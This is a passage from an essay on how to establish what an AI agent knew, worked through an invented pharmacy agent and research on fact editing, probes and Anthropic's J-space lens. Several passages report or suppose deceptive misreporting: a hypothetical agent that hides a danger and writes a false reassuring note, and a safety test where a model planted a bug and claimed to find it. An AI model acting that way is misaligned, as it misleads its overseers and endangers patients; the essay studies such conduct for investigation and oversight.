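If feed-forward layers store facts, it should be possible to change a fact by editing one of those layers. Meng and colleagues developed a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this. They treat the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a table that converts keys into values. Here a key is the whole pattern of coefficients that a subject produces, whereas Geva and colleagues give each memory its own key. To store the claim that the Space Needle is in Paris, Meng and colleagues need a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris".

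They obtain $k_*$ by averaging the pattern over a set of short random texts that end with the subject's name. They find $v_*$ by searching for an output that makes "Paris" as likely as possible while leaving the model's general idea of the Space Needle alone. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ shows why this works. The term $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*$ cancels, leaving $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which is $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The edit therefore replaces one association and disturbs the others as little as possible.

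In a test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the same kind of edit in Mamba, a non-transformer language model, so the idea of weights as a table of associations is not limited to transformers.

A successful edit shows that changing one matrix is enough to change the answer, but not that the original fact was in that matrix. Meng and colleagues themselves conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact. The models in these experiments were also much smaller than the ones companies now deploy as agents. But the general account is still current. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives essentially the same formula as Geva and colleagues, and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation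 of what the feed-forward layers do.

### How far a stored fact reaches

Editing a fact in a model's weights can change its responses to some prompts but not others. Chalmers discusses an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed more than the wording of one sentence. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "The Eiffel Tower". Edits also seem to apply to words rather than concepts, so an edit involving "cheese" may not affect "fromage". Even rewording a prompt can make an edit fail. One of the rival editing methods that Meng and colleagues tested carried the new fact over to a paraphrase in only 47.2% of cases.

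Edits are artificial, and a fact that appears many times in training may be stored more robustly. Still, the failure in one direction does not seem to be limited to edited facts. Goldstein and Levinstein list a 2024 paper by Berglund, Tong and colleagues whose title reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", a pattern known as the reversal curse. Suppose the pharmacy agent's training text mentioned the danger only in descriptions of simvastatin. The agent might then answer correctly when asked what simvastatin patients should avoid, but leave out simvastatin when asked the same about clarithromycin.

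Drawing conclusions from a fact takes more than storing it. Hase and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that a system with beliefs should give the same answer when a question is reworded and accept what follows from what it already accepts. For example, a model that agrees that a viper is a vertebrate should also agree that a viper has a brain. The models they tested, which had around 100 million weights, were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time and had a mixed record on logical consequences.

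Three years later, in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) put similar questions to larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Each test had a fact ("Birds have wings"), a link ("A blackbird is a bird") and a conclusion ("Blackbirds have wings"). They counted a model as coherent if it accepted all three, and incoherent if it accepted the fact and the link but rejected the conclusion. Larger models tended to be more coherent, but the trend was weak and had exceptions.

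A model may thus produce a stored fact only when prompted with one particular wording, or it may produce the fact in response to many wordings and use it to draw conclusions. In the pharmacy example, the model needs to use the fact when handling an order even if nobody has mentioned interactions. A yes-or-no column headed "Danger stored in the weights" doesn't show these differences.

### Knowledge as a share of situations

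Ward and colleagues define traits in a way that makes reach measurable. They specify a range of inputs, score the model's responses, and say that the model has the trait consistently on that range if its scores vary little. Dispositional knowledge can be defined along similar lines. Let $D$ be a stated range of situations, each with a probability, and let $t$ be a threshold. A model has dispositional knowledge of a true fact $p$, relative to $D$ and $t$, if

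$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\left[\text{the model affirms } p \text{ in situation } c\right] \ge t$$

Anyone applying the definition has to specify in advance what counts as affirming the danger. When a person asks about the drugs, the agent only has to say that they are dangerous together. When the agent is processing an order, it has to hold the order because of the interaction. The test should also include harmless pairs, because otherwise an agent that objects to every combination would pass without having learned anything about these two drugs.

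Suppose an investigator sets the threshold at 80%, then gives the pharmacy agent 100 direct questions about simvastatin and clarithromycin and 100 orders that contain both drugs. The agent confirms the danger in 96 of its answers but puts only 12 of the orders on hold. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of Case 2.

| Range of situations | Share in which the agent affirms the danger | Dispositional knowledge? |
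|---|---|---|
| Direct questions only | 96% | Yes |
| Nine questions for every order | 87.6% | Yes |
| Equal numbers of questions and orders | 54% | No |
| Orders only | 12% | No |

If $q$ is the proportion of direct questions in the range, the agent's score is $0.96q + 0.12(1-q)$, which reaches 80% only when $q$ is at least about 0.81. Whether the agent counts as knowing about the interaction therefore depends on the mix of questions, even though its weights stay the same. A company could honestly report that the model knows about the interaction when selling it as a chatbot for patients, and that it doesn't when selling it as an order checker.

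Chalmers's view of unstable answers fits the middle rows. He suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief, and he compares this with Schwitzgebel's "in-between" cases. The share measures how far in between the model is. It also makes explicit the dependence on purpose that Schwitzgebel illustrated with his computer.

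The natural range for an investigator to use is the work the agent was doing, which here is checking orders. The range is too narrow if it contains only the order that harmed the patient, with the same wording and the same random choices. The agent approved that order, so it would score zero, every failure would count as ignorance, and Case 2 would be indistinguishable from Case 1. A range of varied orders containing the same two drugs avoids this. Repeating the same order with new random choices is also informative. An agent that holds the order in 40 runs out of 100 can sometimes retrieve the fact when given that order, like the people in Tulving's experiment who recalled a word on one attempt and missed it on the next.

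Whatever range is chosen, the definition counts only what the model affirms, so a model that hides what it has stored, as the agent in Case 4 might, will get a low share. A low share is good evidence that a fact is missing or unreachable only if there is reason to think the model is answering honestly. Evidence from inside the model could help. Researchers look for it by training "probes" to read information from activations, though probes have their own problems.

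### Predicting one answer from the others

The invented agent affirms the danger in 96% of one kind of situation and 12% of another. Whether real models are that uneven is an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied a version of it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether an observer who has seen some of a model's responses to a case can infer a single degree of belief from them and use it to predict the model's other responses to that case.

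The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model had to assess whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and from social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case was presented with 16 separate prompts: one asked for a probability, two asked for a judgement on a five-point scale, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some decision prompts stated a probability above which the model should act, while others described a bet or how bad different errors would be relative to each other.

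Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability of a yes is given by

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds $z/(1-z)$. The condition $\beta_j > 0$ means that a higher degree of belief must always make a yes more likely. This restriction matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could fit almost any behaviour and would say nothing about belief.

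For the most capable models, the inferred belief predicted responses that the observer had not seen. It ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions remained accurate for decision types and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. The results were much worse for less capable models, which also showed framing effects, often needing a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest model.

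A single question was also more informative for the stronger models. In the best of them, the answer to a plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of an estimate based on all the other responses. This is some reason to expect that a capable model that answers direct questions about a fact correctly will also act on that fact when deciding, and so to doubt that agents like the invented one are common among the best models.

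This is only partly reassuring, because all 16 prompts directed the model to the matter on which Smolin and Wilder were measuring its belief. A prompt about testing a patient for kidney disease brings up kidney disease, but an order for an antibiotic does not mention muscle damage. The study shows that capable models respond consistently when a prompt raises the question, but not how often they raise it themselves. It also concerns judgements about particular patients and players, which depend heavily on information in the context, rather than general facts learned in training. Smolin and Wilder restrict their claims to single decisions and suggest extending the method to other tasks. One suitable task would be a sequence of routine drug orders with an occasional dangerous pair.

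### Who holds the stored fact

When a pharmacist forgets a drug interaction, it is clear whose memory failed, but this is less clear with a language model, because its weights may be in use in thousands of conversations at once. Suppose the same model runs a pharmacy agent and a telephone helpline. On Monday, the helpline tells a caller never to take clarithromycin with simvastatin. On Tuesday, the pharmacy agent approves both drugs for someone else. Whether the AI knew of the danger depends on whether "the AI" means the model or the running copy that handled the order.

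Hase and colleagues distinguish beliefs *of* a model from knowledge *in* it. A model may contain a lot that counts as knowledge for the people who consult it, but whether the model itself knows any of it is a separate question. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a related suggestion that language models are more like libraries than speakers. If a pharmacy has a reference book that records the danger, nobody would infer from this that the pharmacist on duty knew of it. If weights are like the book, then the fact in Case 2 is stored in the model, but we can infer very little from that about what the agent knows.

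The comparison with a book is imperfect because a pharmacist has to fetch the book and read it, whereas the weights themselves process the order and no separate part of the agent reads them. It may therefore be better to think of the knower as an instance, meaning the weights together with the text in one context window. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a view of this kind as a reply to the objection that models are too erratic to have beliefs. If a model writes poetry with one user and plays chess with another, perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. They also consider a rival reply, in which one stable agent tells different people different things, perhaps to please them, and its inconsistent answers are evidence of lying.

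Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much instances of one model differ. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each write five separate chains of thought about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates from each chain. The chain accounted for about half of the variation in estimates for the same case, whereas it should have made no difference if beliefs belonged entirely to the weights. Responses that followed one chain still helped to predict responses that followed another, though usually less well than responses from the same chain did. These results fit a mixed view, on which instances inherit much from the shared weights and then diverge as they reason, but Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled who the believer is.

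Treating the instance as the believer also changes how far Helton's objection applies. The weights cannot respond to the bulletin about new trials, but an instance with the bulletin in its context can, and it will keep giving the revised answer while the text remains there. Its disposition to call the pair dangerous or safe depends on both the weights and the context. An instance can therefore have dispositional beliefs that respond to evidence, though they end with the session unless another part of the system saves them.

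Investigators can repeatedly test new copies of the pharmacy agent with the same weights, system prompt and order, whereas they can't recreate the pharmacist as she was on the afternoon of the error. A high score on a test without that prompt and order shows only that the fact is in the weights. The pharmacy's instructions might make the fact harder for the agent to retrieve, for example by telling it to process each item separately. Google DeepMind's definitions refer to what the AI system knew, and a system includes such instructions, so investigators should measure the share of situations on the agent as the pharmacy had deployed it.

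## Facts represented in a model's activations

The agents in Cases 2 and 3 both have information about the danger stored in their weights, and both approve the order. They differ only in what their activations represent while they process the order. To tell the agents apart, an investigator has to work out what the activations, a long list of unlabelled numbers, represent. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations.

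### How a probe works

To build a probe for the pharmacy, an investigator would run the agent on several thousand orders and save the activation at one layer and one token of each. A pharmacist would label every order as dangerous or harmless, and the probe would learn to predict the label from the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write a linear probe as

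$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and for each label $A$ has one row of numbers and $b$ has one number. Together they give each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ but leaves the model itself unchanged.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and that training produces

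$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the top row is for "dangerous" and the bottom row for "harmless". An order with the activation $(2, 1)$ scores $2 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$ for "dangerous" and $-1 + 1 + 0 = 0$ for "harmless". The probability of "dangerous" is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^0)$, or about 88%. An order with the activation $(0, 1)$ scores 0 and 1, which makes the probability of "dangerous" about 27%.

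Even if the probe labels 95% of new orders correctly, the agent's activations may not represent the danger. The activations carry the names of the drugs, and the probe may have learned to infer the danger from those names after training on thousands of labelled orders. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could succeed even on the agent in Case 1, which never learned of the danger.

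### Checking whether the probe has learned the answer itself

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same probe a control task that the model cannot have learned. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word in a text with one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

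| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier to memorise tags.

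In the pharmacy, the investigator could toss a coin for each pair of drugs and use the result as the label every time that pair appears. If the probe learns these labels as well as the real ones, its success is not evidence about the agent. Random labels would not expose another possible problem, which is that if most of the dangerous orders in the training set contained clarithromycin, the probe might do well by detecting clarithromycin alone. The set should therefore include many orders that combine clarithromycin with something harmless.

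Some recent work uses controls designed to rule out a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of thought into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the two models, the average gap was 0.284 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clearer result for small networks trained on a parity task. The real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels were right 49.8% to 50.2% of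 the time, no better than guessing.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. The control task assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations may contain information that helps with the random task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive because researchers can't tell whether the probe has used irrelevant features.

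### Decoding, representing and judging

If the probe passes every control, the investigator can say that information about the danger can be decoded from the agent's activations. The claim that the agent represents the proposition that the drugs are dangerous together is stronger, and the claim that it judges this proposition to be true is stronger still.

Chalmers observes that theories of representation usually appeal to information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to occur when cats are present, and the system uses it as a representation of cats if it guides cat-related processing and behaviour. A probe measures only information, and correlations are easy to find. Researchers can get stronger evidence of representation by changing the activations and observing the effects. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with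 a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their probe could read from the activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on one square read as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there.

This is compatible with Case 3, where the representation has no effect on what the agent does, because a state can keep its meaning on occasions when nothing uses it. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank even when the driver isn't looking. Likewise, if a pattern of activation leads the agent to warn people about the two drugs in other conversations, the pattern can represent the danger in the one order where it makes no difference.

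A system can represent a proposition without judging it true. Chalmers's example is a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and we can't tell which from the concepts alone. Even if we knew the proposition, we wouldn't know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal, or is merely supposing it for the sake of argument.

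The pharmacy agent's system prompt tells it to hold any dangerous combination, so the concept of danger may be active on every order, even one for a single harmless painkiller. An agent that concludes "this combination is not dangerous" also uses the concept, so its activation alone doesn't show that the agent judged an order dangerous. To find evidence of a judgement, investigators should compare orders that have the same system prompt and differ only in whether the drugs are dangerous together. They should also include harmless orders that mention danger.

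### Which proposition must be active

So far "the danger" has meant the general fact that simvastatin and clarithromycin are dangerous together. Nothing more specific could have been in the weights, because training ended before the patient's order existed. Activations can also represent facts about the order, which gives the investigator several propositions to look for:

- Simvastatin and clarithromycin are dangerous together.
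- This order contains both drugs.
- This order is dangerous.

The agent can learn only from its context window that the order contains both drugs. Chalmers describes experiments showing that models represent facts of this kind. Belinda Li and colleagues gave a model sentences about a miniature world, such as one stating that a key was in a chest, then trained probes to identify the chest's contents from the model's activations. The model's weights could not have stored the key's location, because the story was newly written.

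Feng and colleagues went further and read out whole propositions. They used one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to determine which name belongs with which country. With these they could recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. This matching also matters in a pharmacy. If the context contains orders for one patient who takes simvastatin and another who takes clarithromycin, both drug concepts may be active although nobody is in danger, because neither patient takes both drugs.

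The general fact can also come from the context, such as a system prompt that includes a rule against the pair. A fact can therefore be active in a model that hasn't stored it, and the reverse is also possible.

An agent might also represent both the general fact and the contents of the order without concluding that the order is dangerous. David Lewis's three conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway show that people, too, can fail to connect their beliefs. DeepMind's definitions depend on whether the system knew that its outputs would have harmful consequences, and the general fact isn't about any output. If a probe detects only the general fact, the investigator still has to find out whether the agent applied it to this patient. A pharmacist holding both boxes would go from "these two are dangerous together" to "this order is dangerous" so readily that we would hardly distinguish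 the two thoughts. Whether language models take that step as readily is an empirical question.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Much of the recent evidence comes from a method that doesn't require researchers to choose a proposition in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Anthropic, looked for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the final activations from which the model chooses its words. In the notation used earlier, with $L$ for the final layer,

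$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i',L}}{\partial h_{i,l}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}(h_{i,l}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W \operatorname{norm}(J_l h_{i,l})\big)$$

The derivative measures how the activation at token $i$ and layer $l$ affects the final activation at token $i'$, which is the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general readiness to produce a word. $W$ is the matrix the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for words, and "norm" rescales the numbers before $W$ is applied. The output is a ranked list of words for each token and layer.

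Each word corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the part of an activation that can be written as a combination of a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. This part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

The J-space is small, but it largely determines what a model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and name it, its answer was "soccer", which the lens had shown just before. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the answer changed to "rugby". They also represented concepts without using the lens and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping only the inside part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5%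 when they swapped the outside part.

### Putting two facts together

The standard test of whether a model combines facts internally is a question with an unstated middle step. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can go from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. But it might instead have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, so a correct answer alone does not show that it represented Texas along the way. Anthropic researchers traced this case inside a model in March 2025.

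Gurnee and colleagues tested the middle step by changing it. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this type, similar swaps changed the answer to match the new middle step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

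The model seems to have used the animal before it computed the number. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, and swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the model, by about 17% of its depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contains some of the number 6, in which case the swap would not be evidence of reasoning. In a calculation with two hidden steps, $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order, from earlier to later layers.

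They then trained ordinary probes for the middle step in 90 questions and split each probe's direction in the same way. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the J-space contents fixed, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space. These results are good evidence that capable models can join two facts in a single forward pass, without writing out the middle step.

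The questions in these experiments require the model to combine the facts, but a prescription order doesn't include a question about whether the drugs interact. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. Before giving a model a passage, they asked it either to predict the next word, which required it to follow the passage's tense, or to say when the events took place. The model used the right tense in both cases, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the model had been asked about the time of the events. An investigator's question about the two drugs could likewise bring the danger into the J-space when the original order had not.

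A model's activations can also represent a danger that nobody has asked about. In another test, a user reported taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. While the model was still processing that sentence, the lens showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. Since only the dose differed, this suggests that the model was representing the larger dose as dangerous. An earlier version of the model, trained only to predict text, showed no such reaction.

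The Tylenol result makes Case 2 look less likely for a well-trained model, while the experiment with tenses makes it look more likely. Neither involves a pair of drugs among the other details of a routine order. Recognising an overdose requires combining one drug with one number, and a user's description of taking too much of a drug is more conspicuous than another prescription in a queue.

### Is the J-space a better match for occurrent belief?

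A model's activations carry details such as the part of speech of each word and the number of characters in each line, so a model would have an enormous number of occurrent beliefs if every fact that a probe can decode counted as one. The J-space is much more selective. A model can report the contents of the J-space and use them for many purposes, which fits the Stanford Encyclopedia's description of an occurrent belief as one retrieved for active use in reasoning or planning. In one experiment, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent accordingly.

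However, some information that a model is using never appears in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place. It must have kept track of the number of characters, yet the lens showed no numbers. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the lens. A swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines.

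This is a problem for anyone who equates occurrent belief with the contents of the J-space. The line length was occurrent on Bartlett's definition, because it was active when the model used it. Requiring that the model be able to report the information would bring back something close to the consciousness-based definition that Bartlett rejects. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to conscious access in humans, meaning that information is available for report and reasoning, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

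The pharmacy agent might likewise recall the interaction without using its J-space. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts, but the detailed results are more mixed. Suppressing the most active J-space directions barely changed scores on multiple-choice questions. On trivia questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself, the suppression lowered Sonnet 4.5's score to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

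Chalmers's problem of concepts without propositions also applies to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The presence of a concept also doesn't show that the model believes anything about it. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made the concept more likely to appear than not mentioning it, much as people find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to.

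Anthropic published several independent assessments of the work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, is broadly favourable and includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the human brain that inspired the study, see close parallels between the theory and the findings. They note, however, that the brain sustains its contents through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a forward pass.

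Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing in the same collection, think the study provides strong evidence that some representations are available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single unified system. They also warn that the J-space may only approximate the relevant set of representations, because it depends on the model's vocabulary. For example, the model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, but the lens would show "dog" for both.

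Finding "interaction" or "dangerous" in the J-space during a dangerous order, but not during a comparable harmless one, would be good evidence that the model's knowledge of the danger was active. Finding neither word during the dangerous order would be much weaker evidence that this knowledge was inactive.

### How long a fact stays active

An agent's decision extends over many tokens, and a fact may be active at some of them but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave models lists of 80 words and checked which ones appeared in the lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared at any point. Related words lasted longer, apparently because the model focused on their shared category, but a change of subject soon displaced them. After a list of eight animals, a single colour word made colours dominate the readout.

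A danger that the pharmacy agent notices while reading one line of an order could therefore be gone from the J-space a few lines later. It might still affect the decision, because attention lets a model retrieve what it computed at earlier tokens. Requiring the danger to be active at the exact token where the agent approves the order would be too strict, because it would exclude a danger that the agent had just noticed and could still retrieve.

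A more reasonable window starts when the agent has read the names of both drugs, since no earlier activation can represent the pair, and ends with the output that commits the agent to the approval. Sometimes the representation of the danger becomes active only afterwards, while the agent is writing its note. In that case, it was not active when the agent approved the order, but it was active when the agent left the approval uncorrected. DeepMind's definition of a mistake refers to a short sequence of outputs, which could include the note as well as the approval.

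Searching a whole window also increases the risk of false alarms. Reading 200 tokens at 25 layers each produces 5,000 readings, so a probe that gives a false positive once in 1,000 readings would give five, on average, for a harmless order. The investigator should therefore look for a signal that persists across neighbouring tokens or layers, and set the threshold by running the same search on harmless orders.

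An agent that works on a task for days normally represents the same facts again on each call, as long as the earlier text remains in its context. If the software drops the passage that revealed a danger, the agent may approve an order without actively representing the danger it noticed the day before.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

The pharmacy agent writes no chain of thought, but many agents do, and their text is much easier to read than their activations. If an agent writes that clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin in the blood, the fact was very probably active when it wrote that. A model can also do part of its reasoning in writing. Suppressing the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

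But a model can represent things that it never writes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence. In a safety test, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the reports, but its reply didn't mention them.

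A record can also be incomplete because a fact may appear in the activations before it appears in the text. In another test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and claim to have found it. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed its plan. "Fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

A model's description of its own reasoning may be wrong as well as incomplete. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. If an order-checking agent wrote that it had considered only the doses, an investigator could not conclude that the interaction had never been active. A statement that it had checked for interactions would not establish that it had, either.

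## Facts used in the decision, and whether the three come apart

A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a pharmacist may want to check a dose with a doctor and also ask about a job at the surgery. If she rings the surgery only because of the dose, her interest in the job is still a reason to call, but it doesn't explain why she called.

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the difference is causal. He thought that reasons must be causes because nothing else could explain how we can have many reasons for an action but act on only one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. The course notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* describe a reason, in his view, as a favourable attitude towards some kind of action combined with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. The pharmacist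 wants to prevent overdoses and believes that ringing will help, and together this desire and belief caused the call. Her interest in the job was just as real, but it had no effect on this occasion.

The agents in Cases 3 and 4 differ in much the same way. Both represent the danger, but this affects what the agent does only in Case 4.

### Measuring use

To find out whether an agent used a represented fact, an investigator can change the representation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent becomes more or less likely to act as it did. The size of the effect is

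$$U = \Pr(\text{act} \mid \text{representation left alone}) - \Pr(\text{act} \mid \text{representation changed})$$

The agent used the fact in that act if $U$ is not zero. $U$ is positive if representing the fact made the act more likely, and negative if it made the act less likely. In a well-behaved pharmacy agent, representing the danger should make approval much less likely.

Suppose an investigator runs each agent 1,000 times on the original order and 1,000 times with the representation of the danger removed. The investigator records how often the agent approves the order and how often it writes that it has checked for interactions and found none. The results below are invented.

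| | Output | Representation left alone | Representation removed | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3 | Approval | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Case 3 | Reassuring note | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Case 4 | Approval | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Case 4 | Reassuring note | 91% | 3% | 88 points |

An investigator has to calculate $U$ for every output that contributed to the harm. In Case 4, the agent would have approved the order even if it had not represented the danger. The representation affected only its note to the pharmacist, but that note contributed to the patient's harm. An investigator who looked only at approvals would wrongly conclude that the agent did not use the representation.

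The agent may have used the fact even if the measured value is zero. With 1,000 runs in each condition and an approval rate of 97%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test cannot rule out a smaller effect. The agent may also represent the danger in several places, each enough on its own to produce the note. Removing one would then change nothing even though the agent was using the fact, so the investigator would have to remove all of them.

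A value above zero can be misleading too. Bill Brewer discusses Davidson's example of an exhausted climber who desperately wants to be rid of her partner's weight on the rope. She realises that she could let go, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her belief and desire caused the fall, but she did not drop him for that reason. Similarly, suppose that the danger prompts the pharmacy agent to start writing a long warning, but the warning exceeds a length limit and the software treats the incomplete message as an approval. The approval depends on the agent's representation of the danger, even though the agent was trying to prevent the approval. To test whether the danger guided the note in Case 4, the investigator could tell the agent that nobody will read its notes. If it wrote the reassurance to avoid a check, it should then stop writing it.

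### Changing one representation and nothing else

Calculating $U$ requires a way to alter one representation inside a model. Studies from around 2020, including work by Elazar and colleagues, often did this by projection, which removes from an activation whatever a linear probe relies on. The small probe in the previous section had one row of numbers for "dangerous", $(1, 0.5)$, and one for "harmless", $(-0.5, 1)$. Only the difference between the rows, $w = (1.5, -0.5)$, affects which label the probe prefers. Projection subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

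$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For the order with activation $(2, 1)$, both $w \cdot h$ and $w \cdot w$ are 2.5, so $h'$ is $(0.5, 1.5)$, and the probe's probability of "dangerous" falls from 88% to 38%. For the order with activation $(0, 1)$, $h'$ is $(0.3, 0.9)$, and the probability rises from 27% to 38%, so the probe no longer distinguishes the two orders. If the model's output also changes, this is some evidence that the model was using the same information.

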